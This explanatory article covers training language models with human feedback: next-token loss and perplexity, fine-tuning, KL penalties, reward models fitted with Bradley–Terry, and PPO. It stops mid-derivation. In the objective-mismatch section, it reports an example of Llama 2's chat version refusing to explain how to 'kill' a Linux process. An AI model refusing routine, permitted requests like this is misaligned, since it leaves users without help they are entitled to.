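# Learning the training objective from human feedback instead of relying on next-token prediction

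## How language models are trained to predict, and how a task becomes a prediction

Learning the training objective from human feedback is a way to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict existing text. They then collect people's judgments of the text the model produces, turn those judgments into a score, and train the model further to produce text that scores well. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, argued that text prediction would run into limits as a training objective and named learning the objective from people as one remedy.

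### Tokens and the next-token loss

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text (often a word or part of a word) from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, has 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). The method for building the list starts with the 256 possible bytes and merges pieces that often occur together, so common words get their own tokens and the model can still spell out any string.

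Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole text is then a product. For three tokens, with the bar standing for "given":

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Suppose the training text is "The cat sat", and each word is one token. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "cat" 0.05 after "The", and "sat" 0.5 after "The cat". The probability of the whole text is the product of these, 0.005. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average of their negative natural logarithms. These are 1.61, 3.00 and 0.69, so the loss is 1.77. Most of it comes from "cat", the token with the lowest probability. If the model had given "cat" a probability of 0.10, its term would have been 2.30 and the loss 1.54. The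 training algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, would affect the loss. It then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process on new text.

Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Here it is about 5.8, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet, Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3. The previous best for models with no training on that collection was 35.8.

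Next-token prediction needs no human labels, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. Wang (2026) says in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that this is why the method scales to massive collections of text, and still describes token prediction as a central objective for training modern language models. An objective whose targets are computed from the raw data alone is called self-supervised. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the web.

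The result is a base model, whose behavior can surprise people who have only used chatbots. Nathan Lambert's 2026 textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the example of prompting one with a question about the capital of France. The model may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and then Italy, since lists of quiz questions are common on the web. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, correctly completed a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, then continued with unrelated headlines and scraps of web page. Both outputs are reasonable continuations of the text but not much use as answers.

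### Turning a task into a prediction

To get useful work from a base model, a user has to write a prompt, an opening whose likely continuation is the work itself. Summarizing is the standard example. People often end long posts on the discussion site Reddit with "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a line or two of summary. A model that predicts such posts well should therefore assign a high probability to a summary when the prompt is a post followed by "TL;DR:".

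*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used about three million Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters themselves. The model was given the forum name, the title, the post and then "TL;DR:", and it continued the text with a summary. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before a date at the beach. His own summary says that he is terrified and asks what to bring and what to do.

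Radford and colleagues tested the effect of the cue. They gave GPT-2 news articles with "TL;DR:" at the end, let it generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The average score was 21.4 with the cue and 15.0 without it, so a few characters of text had shifted the model toward summarizing. The summaries were still poor. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, the article's first three sentences scored 31.6, and GPT-2 often confused details such as how many cars had been in a crash.

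Other wordings can serve the same purpose. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) lists several for summarizing, from the instruction "Summarize this document" to a short story in which a college roommate asks what the article means and the narrator recaps it in layman's terms. The story sets up a text in which a summary has to come next, without an instruction to write one.

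A prompt can also contain worked examples. Brown and colleagues distinguished three settings for GPT-3:

- In the zero-shot setting, the prompt holds only an instruction in ordinary language.
- In the one-shot setting, it holds one solved example as well.
- In the few-shot setting, it holds as many solved examples as fit, typically 10 to 100 within the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once.

The model's parameters stay fixed in all three. A few-shot prompt for translation might give a dozen English sentences, each with its French version, followed by one more English sentence on its own. The likely continuation is the French version of that last sentence. For multiple-choice questions, the experimenter compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and picks the most probable one, so the model doesn't need to generate an answer.

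LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, is the clearest case of examples doing what a bare prompt could not. Nothing in a bare passage indicates that the missing word must end the sentence, so a language model also gives probability to valid words that would continue it. Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with a line for the missing word, an arrow and the answer ("Alice went to visit her friend", a blank, then "Bob"). With several such examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 86.4% right, compared with 76.2% with none. With a single example it got only 72.5%, perhaps because it needed several to pick up the pattern. The format also lowered the score of the smallest model in the study by almost 20 points. Phrasing a task as a prediction therefore takes skill, and a phrasing that suits one model can fail with another.

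### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers can also change the model instead of the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example prompts with good answers, written or chosen by people, and continue training the model on them. The loss is still the average negative log-probability, but it usually counts only the tokens of the answer. If the example is the question about the capital of France followed by "The capital of France is Paris", the question affects the model's predictions but adds nothing to the loss, so the model learns to produce answers, not questions. Developers also use a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the model smaller. According to the RLHF Book, the makers of the open model OLMo 2 used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in the original training and 0.00001 in fine-tuning.

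Radford and colleagues argued that if the training text already contains tasks written out with their solutions, the loss on the solutions is the loss on the whole text, evaluated over only some of its tokens. A model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would therefore also predict the solutions as well as possible, so in principle it would need no separate supervision. They called this setting "slightly toy". In preliminary experiments, large models did learn the tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

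### Policy, reward and KL divergence

The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts to the scores they receive. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) pointed out that any language model is already a policy, because it assigns a probability, written π(y | x), to each output y that could follow a prompt x. A reward, r(x, y), is a single number for how good an output is. It might come from a person, a program that checks the answer, or a reward model, which is a network that imitates people's judgments.

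The goal of training is then to raise the average reward of the policy's own outputs. Suppose a model can write only three summaries of a certain post.

| Summary | Reward | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Training raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1.1. The algorithm samples summaries from the model, looks up their rewards and adjusts the parameters. In the simplest version, the adjustment is the one next-token training would make on the sampled text, multiplied by the reward minus the average reward. This makes summaries with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The model could already produce summary C, and training made it more common without anyone writing it as an example answer. A summary that the model never samples gets no reward and has no direct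 effect on training.

Pushed far enough, this process would put all the probability on C, and the model could end up far from the ordinary language it started with. To track that distance, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the policy π and a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

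The sum runs over all possible outputs. For the three summaries it is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or −0.21 + 0 + 0.55, which comes to about 0.35 nats, the same unit as the loss above. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping them here gives 0.28 nats. A policy that always wrote C would have a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from the reference.

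Developers commonly use the divergence as a penalty. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β is a weight the developer chooses. With β at 0.5, the policy in the last column of the table scores 1.10 − 0.17 = 0.93. The policy that always writes C scores lower, at 2.00 − 1.15 = 0.85, even though its average reward is almost twice as high.

Real models have too many possible outputs to sum over, so the algorithm averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over outputs sampled from the policy. Ziegler and colleagues let their models move 6 nats from the reference when training for vivid description and 10 nats when training for cheerful sentiment, on continuations of 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical output of the trained policy is about 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the reference, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

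Wang notes that the next-token loss equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence between the true distribution of the next token and the model's. Next-token training therefore moves the model toward the distribution of its training text. Training on a reward can move the model away from that distribution, and the KL penalty discourages this.

### Two kinds of target

Next-token training and supervised fine-tuning both use the next token in existing text as the target. Human judgment can still affect training through the choice of text. Radford and colleagues built GPT-2's training set from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three "karma", a rough count of readers' approval. But once a page is in the set, its loss doesn't depend on how much readers liked it. Stiennon and colleagues observe that the loss also doesn't distinguish between a serious error, such as making up a fact,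 and a trivial one, such as picking a different synonym.

The beach post's author summed it up as a first date after three years in a relationship, and next-token training treats those words as the right answer. His summary leaves out that it was his first date ever and that the two of them would be cycling there, and someone who had read the post might prefer a summary that included those details. The original page doesn't record such a preference. The preference compares whole summaries and doesn't determine what any single word should be, so, as Lambert puts it in *Course Prereqs*, a set of lecture slides, there is no next-token target for "preferred". Training toward better outputs therefore needs a target that ranks or scores what the model writes, and the ranking has to come from outside the text, either from people or from a check on the result.

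## The argument that a fixed prediction target falls short

Brown and colleagues argued against relying on next-token prediction alone in one paragraph of the GPT-3 paper's limitations section. They had just listed some of the model's failures. Its longer texts repeated themselves, lost coherence and sometimes contradicted earlier sentences. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and did little better than chance on some tests that involve comparing two sentences. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3's left-to-right design might partly explain these failures. But they considered it a more fundamental limitation that scaling up any model of this kind may eventually run into the limits of its training objective, if it hasn't already.

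The argument against a fixed next-token prediction target has three parts. First, the objective weights every token equally, so it doesn't distinguish the tokens that matter most. Second, it requires every task to be framed as prediction, although the main job of a useful system, such as a virtual assistant, is arguably to pursue a goal. Third, a model that learns only from text has no contact with video or the physical world, so it lacks much of the context that people bring to language.

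"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" concluded that scaling up pure self-supervised prediction was likely to hit limits and that developers would probably have to add a different approach. It named three promising ones, which were learning the objective function from humans (citing Ziegler and colleagues), fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding other kinds of data such as images. This was a forecast, since the paper's experiments included no other training objective for comparison.

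Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published a related argument later the same year. They were concerned with supervised fine-tuning on summaries that people wrote, and they gave three causes of the gap between that objective and good summaries:

- The loss doesn't separate serious errors from trivial ones, as mentioned earlier.
- The model has to spread its probability over all the human examples, including the bad ones.
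- In training the model continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own. Its own text can drift away from anything in the training data, and quality can fall as a result.

### Equal weight for every token

Suppose a training text is a 20-token sentence about a chess match. One token is the winner's name, and the other 19 are a matter of style. Model X assigns a probability of about 0.95 to each style token, a loss of 0.05 nats per token, and 0.95 to the correct name. Model Y predicts the style tokens perfectly but assigns only 0.40 to the correct name.

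| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the 19 style tokens | 0.95 | 0 |
| Loss on the name | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Total loss | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Samples with the correct name | 95% | 40% |
| Samples identical to the original text | 37% | 40% |

Y has the better loss even though it names the wrong winner in 60% of its samples. The total loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of reproducing the whole text exactly, and the last row shows that Y would do this slightly more often. X departs from the original wording in about 61% of its samples, but few readers would mind reading that a game "started" instead of "began".

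Multiplying the loss on the name by more than about 1.1 reverses the ranking. With a weight of 10, X has a loss of 1.46 and Y has a loss of 9.16. It is hard to know which token should get the extra weight, because nothing in raw text marks it.

However, training doesn't affect every token equally, even when the weights are equal. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, a small increase in that token's score lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p. The rate is 0.60 for the name in Y and about 0.05 for each style token in X, so further training of Y would go almost entirely toward predicting the name. Equal weighting does harm when a model can't avoid some errors, or when a developer uses the loss to choose between two models.

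*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in real models. One of its tests fills a long prompt with lines that each assign a number to a made-up label, such as "tender-clause", and then asks for the number on one of the lines. Most of the expected answer repeats the question, and only the number depends on finding the right line. In two models, with prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to accuracy.

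They then looked for decisive tokens in ordinary text, meaning those that became much easier to predict when a model had the whole document and not just the last few lines. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens were decisive. Across nine models, scores on a long-context benchmark had a correlation of −0.18 with ordinary perplexity on those reports and −0.96 with perplexity on the decisive tokens. Giving these tokens more weight in training raised accuracy on the number test by up to 22%.

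In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) also suspect that weighting all tokens equally contributes to poor performance on long texts. Both remedies still use next-token prediction and need no human judgments. The objection to equal weights therefore supports changing the weights, but only sometimes supports learning the objective from people. Fang and colleagues' method finds tokens that depend on distant text, so it wouldn't find an invented fact in a short answer, though a reader would notice it at once.

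A single error is even harder to detect from the average loss when the text is long. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied how transformers, the standard design for language models, copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a model from a broad class of transformers copies one endless string confidently and correctly, it must copy some other long strings wrongly, even though its average loss on them is almost as low. They also tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on a string of zeros and on the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the two losses moved together, while the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed.

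The loss also combines accuracy with confidence, so a more accurate model can have a higher loss. Under the formula Veličković and colleagues use for a choice between two options, a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.80 has an average loss of 0.50. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.995 has an average loss of 0.53, because the formula heavily penalizes confident errors. Whether this is a flaw depends on the use, since someone who relies on the probabilities themselves has good reason to prefer the less accurate model.

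*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with a technique that protects personal data often wrote text with lower perplexity than ordinary fine-tuned models did, but got fewer facts right. Perplexity was measured on the models' own writing, so it reflects fluency rather than training loss, but the result shows that more fluent text isn't necessarily more accurate.

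### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Objective mismatch arises when a developer optimizes one quantity in the hope of improving another that actually matters. They studied control tasks, in which a program learns to predict the result of each action and then uses its predictions to choose actions.

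One of their tasks was to balance a pole on a moving cart. They took a trained prediction model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts, improved slightly. Because they were searching for a bad case, the result shows that good prediction can occur with bad control, but not how often. A comparison of 1,000 models trained in the usual way is better evidence of how often this happens. Likelihood and reward tended to rise together on data from expert runs, but showed no clear relation on data that covered all the situations the cart could be in. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the later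 research and reported that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions.

Lambert and Calandra (2023) applied the idea to language models in *The Alignment Ceiling*. They wrote that next-token prediction suffers from the mismatch because almost all evaluations judge whole outputs, not individual tokens. But most of their paper is about RLHF, where they consider the problem more pressing. Developers fit a reward model to a fixed set of human comparisons, train the policy to score well on the reward model, and then evaluate the policy by some other measure. One step can go well while the next goes badly. In one of their examples, a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. Learning the objective from people replaces one stand-in for quality with another, and it takes experiments to find out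 whether the new one is better.

### What a perfect predictor would still get wrong

Some of the complaints apply only to models that predict imperfectly. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes the usual defense of prediction in terms of a model that gives every possible next token exactly the probability it has in human writing. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, sampling from such a model one token at a time is equivalent to drawing from human writing.

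Equal weighting would not harm this model. The expected loss at each position is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, and multiplying that loss by 10 doesn't change which probabilities minimize it, as long as the weight depends only on the preceding text. The model also wouldn't drift, because the text it generated would have the same distribution as the text it learned from.

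Real models make errors, and the errors add up. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86%. But by the same arithmetic, a small improvement in prediction lets a model complete much longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model that succeeds at every step with probability p and never corrects a mistake has an even chance of completing about ln 0.5 / ln p steps without error. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases that length from 69 steps to 693.

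The defense also depends on training producing something close to a perfect predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple puzzle on which training fails to do this. Several paths lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of all the links and the name of one endpoint, and has to write out the path that leads there. In training, it is given the correct path up to each point, so after the first step it can look up the one link that leads onward. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and once the model has learned this shortcut, little in the training signal teaches it to look ahead. Both architectures they tried failed on new puzzles of the same kind.

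With five paths of ten steps each, a model that used the shortcut and guessed the first step would have an average loss of 0.16 but still take the wrong path 80% of the time, much like model Y. Training the model to predict several future tokens at once solved the problem in some settings. This also changes the prediction target without introducing a reward.

Even a perfect predictor would reproduce the poor writing in its training data. If one Reddit poster in five writes a misleading summary, a perfect predictor of Reddit posts will write misleading summaries at the same rate. Bad examples are common even in standard datasets. Stiennon and colleagues found that for articles in a widely used news dataset, their labelers preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary. The labelers also gave full marks to only 23% of the Reddit summaries they rated. Developers can favor more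 probable outputs when they sample, which often improves quality but can lead to repetition. They can also remove bad examples from the data. People who think prediction is sufficient propose labeling the examples by quality and asking the model for good ones.

The objection that language models lack grounding is more about the data than the objective. People have written plenty about refrigerators, so a model that predicted text perfectly would have learned that cheese doesn't melt in one. It would still lack any knowledge that people never put into words. But developers can also train a model to predict images and video, so the lack of grounding isn't by itself a reason to use human feedback.

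### Acting and predicting

The remaining objection is that useful systems take goal-directed actions. This could refer to a difference between systems or only to two ways of describing the same system. Ziegler and colleagues observed that a language model is already a policy. The same network with the same parameters predicts when a researcher measures its loss and acts when a user uses it to generate text.

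Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that "next-token predictor" describes how a system was shaped but doesn't settle what it is. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, and according to an influential theory the brain learns largely by predicting what it will sense next. Yet someone doing a math problem is thinking about the math. Alexander also cites an Anthropic study of how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares such quantities by rotating the shapes that represent them. Predicting a line break is a next-token task, but nobody could have inferred that method from the objective.

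This is a good answer to people who say that a predictor can't really reason, but it doesn't address Brown and colleagues' complaint about which outputs the objective favors. A model might use good reasoning to work out what a careless poster would write next, and then produce that text. Alexander also accepts that a system's strengths and weaknesses depend on what it learned to predict. His argument applies equally to rewards, since training a model on a reward doesn't mean that the model thinks about reward.

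Researchers can still measure a difference in what models do after a mistake. A page of wrong sums is evidence to a predictor that more will follow. A system trained to give the right answer should ignore the earlier mistakes or correct them.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a list that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then rewrote the conversation to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The larger that share, the worse the models did on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a long, correct history, but errors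 in the history still made them worse.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer, an ability that comes from reinforcement learning, didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the context toward succeeding at the task, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in their context. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason first, so it isn't clear how much the training objective contributed. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models maintained a written counter, which only adds one at each step, under conditions in which the running total fails.

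### The forecast in 2026

Brown and colleagues expected pure prediction to hit limits and developers to need to add something else. The loss hasn't stopped falling, so in that sense prediction hasn't hit a limit, although for a time the field seemed to be heading that way. OpenAI used about a million times as much pretraining for GPT-4 as for GPT-1, as Toby Ord recounts in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, but OpenAI quietly retired it, and companies shifted their effort to reinforcement learning. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that pretraining "isn't dead" and that the pause would end once the returns on reasoning training slowed down.

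Figures released in late 2026 support McGrew. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) discusses OpenAI's measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict code they haven't seen, and concludes that progress continues. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, which is also falling. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterward, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants. A falling loss therefore can't show whether prediction alone would have been enough to make a good assistant.

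As predicted, developers have added to next-token prediction, and they have taken up all the remedies that Brown and colleagues named. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, writes that developers now make base models more useful through supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) calls large-scale reinforcement learning the "core engine" behind the company's M4 model, which also handles images.

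This shows that developers find the extra training worth its cost. Showing that pure prediction would have stalled would require comparing today's models with a pure predictor given as much computing power and equally careful prompting. The success of reinforcement learning also doesn't always support learning from people, since much of it now uses checked outcomes instead of human feedback. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to building intelligence by imitating people at all.

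Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theoretical account of why prediction and reward work well together. They found that a lower loss doesn't always make a model a better starting point for further training, and that coverage matters more. A model has good coverage if it gives good responses enough probability that a reasonable number of samples will include one. In one experiment, the model's predictions kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. But they proved that next-token training tends to produce good coverage if the training text contains good responses to the task.

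Model Y often gets the name wrong, but ten samples from it would include the correct name at least once 99.4% of the time, so training with a reward for correct names could reinforce those samples. If Y gave the correct name a probability of one in a million, ten samples would almost never include it, and training would almost never have a correct sample to reinforce.

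## Learning a reward from human comparisons and training on it, step by step

To reinforce a model's good samples, developers need to score every sample. A program can check whether a summary names the right winner of a chess match, but nobody has written a formula for a good summary. People can often recognize a good output that they could neither write nor define, so developers can learn the reward from human judgments.

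*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to scramble an egg. The engineer would have to define the reward in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how. A rough approximation often produces a robot that scores well without doing what the engineer wanted. The task is also hard to demonstrate if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a person's. But the engineer can still watch two attempts and pick the better one.

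With text, too, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey with the same title, write that supervised fine-tuning needs a single correct answer to imitate, which is hard to specify for qualities such as politeness, tone and safety. According to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a system that only imitates people also can't do much better than they do, while one trained on a learned reward can.

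The argument depends on people being able to judge what they see. In the Atari game Q*bert, Christiano and colleagues' system performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when a program made the comparisons using the game's true score. When people made the comparisons, the system never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

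### From backflips to summaries

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright using 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour.

Reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model scored the rest. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that computing cost about $25 and that five hours of labeling, at the US minimum wage, cost about $36.

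The 2018 Atari paper combined comparisons with demonstrations. The system first imitated people and then improved using a learned reward, an order most language model developers later adopted. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, in work that the GPT-3 paper cites. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, co-authored both the 2017 and 2019 papers.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They used about 5,000 comparisons for each style and 60,000 for summarizing. Their procedure, with later variations, has five steps:

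1. Sample several outputs for each prompt.
2. Ask people which output is best.
3. Fit a reward model to their choices.
4. Train the policy by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.
5. Sample from the new policy and return to step 2.

### Why comparisons and not scores

Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when they had to give a number. On a scale from 1 to 10, two labelers might give the same summary a 5 and a 7 and still agree that it is better than another one. Comparisons do provide less information than grades, since a choice between two summaries doesn't show how much better the winner is.

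Christiano and colleagues compared the two formats by fitting one reward model to comparisons and another to the true total reward of each clip, which is a better score than any person could give. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

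The details of the question vary. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equal or decline to compare them. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four outputs, because a labeler who has already read a long post can judge two more summaries of it with little extra work. Many developers now offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though Lambert notes that they often reduce the answer to a simple choice before training on it. A comparison can be useful even when both answers are wrong, because the winner only has to be better than the alternative.

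### Fitting the reward model

A reward model turns these choices into a score for each output. The standard way to connect the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

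With no reward gap, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings determines the predicted chance that one player beats the other. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

If y_w is the output a person chose and y_l the one they rejected, the loss for that comparison is:

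loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Like the next-token loss, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose the reward model scores summary C one point above summary B. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose C and 1.31 if the labeler chose B.

Each choice shows only which summary won, but many choices together determine the size of the gap in reward. If labelers choose C over B in 73 cases out of 100, the average loss is 0.69 with no gap, 0.58 with a gap of 1 and 0.67 with a gap of 2, so training settles near 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer one output, not how much better they think it is. If everyone chose C because of one small improvement, the loss would keep falling however large the gap grew. Christiano and colleagues restrained such gaps by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted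 chance of a choice can never exceed 95%.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model then starts with the language model's knowledge of text and only has to learn which features of the text people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues trained on each comparison only once to avoid overfitting to a small dataset.

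Adding 5 to every reward changes none of the gaps between them, so comparisons can't determine the zero point of the scale, and developers have to choose it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the Reddit posters' own summaries scored 0 on average. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a standard spread, so a gap of 1 no longer means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

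### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, which in Stiennon and colleagues' work had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries. For each output the policy writes, training uses this adjusted reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The second term, averaged over the policy's outputs, is β times the KL divergence. For a single output, it lowers the reward if the output is more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and raises it if the output is less likely.

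The policy in the first section moved the probabilities of summaries A, B and C from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With β at 1, C's reward of 2 falls by ln 4 to 0.61 because its probability has quadrupled. B's reward stays at 1 because its probability hasn't changed, and A's rises from 0 to 0.69 because its probability has halved. C now has the lowest adjusted reward of the three, so the policy has moved too far toward it, and further training would lower C's probability.

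Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy from putting all its probability on one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, where people judged only how cheerful or descriptive a continuation was. Measuring how well the penalty protects quality requires experiments that track quality and reward together.

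Choosing β is awkward because two runs with the same β can diverge from the reference by quite different amounts. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues instead set a target divergence, raising β slightly when the policy was above the target and lowering it slightly when the policy was below. With a target of 10 nats, a divergence of 11 nats would raise β by 1%. Each update could change β by at most 2%.

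Both OpenAI papers used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of outputs. Ziegler and colleagues used 512 at a time for summaries, and two million in a full run.
2. The reward model scores each finished output, and the program subtracts the penalty.
3. Another network, the value network, estimates at each token how much reward the policy can expect from that point on. If an output does better than the estimate, training makes its tokens more likely, and if it does worse, less likely.
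4. A limit keeps any one batch from changing the policy too much. Once training has raised the probability of a well-rewarded token by a set proportion, commonly 20%, raising it further brings no additional benefit.

The value network's estimate replaces the average reward that the simplest algorithm subtracts. This estimate can account for the difficulty of a particular post, since a summary of a confusing post might score badly by general standards but well for that post. PPO's limit on policy changes matters because PPO trains on each batch several times (four, in Ziegler and colleagues' runs), so by the later passes the policy has changed slightly since it produced the outputs.

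Stiennon and colleagues kept the value network separate from the policy because, when the two shared parameters, early updates to the value estimates could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. Their training therefore involved four networks of the same size: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. PPO requires a lot of compute partly because it uses all four networks and partly because the policy has to keep generating new text.

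### The policy that training aims for

The best possible policy under the penalty has a simple formula. For a given prompt, moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the average adjusted reward into:

average R = −β Σ π(y | x) ln [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the denominator don't add up to one. Let Z(x) be their sum over all possible outputs. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution:

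π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The average adjusted reward is then:

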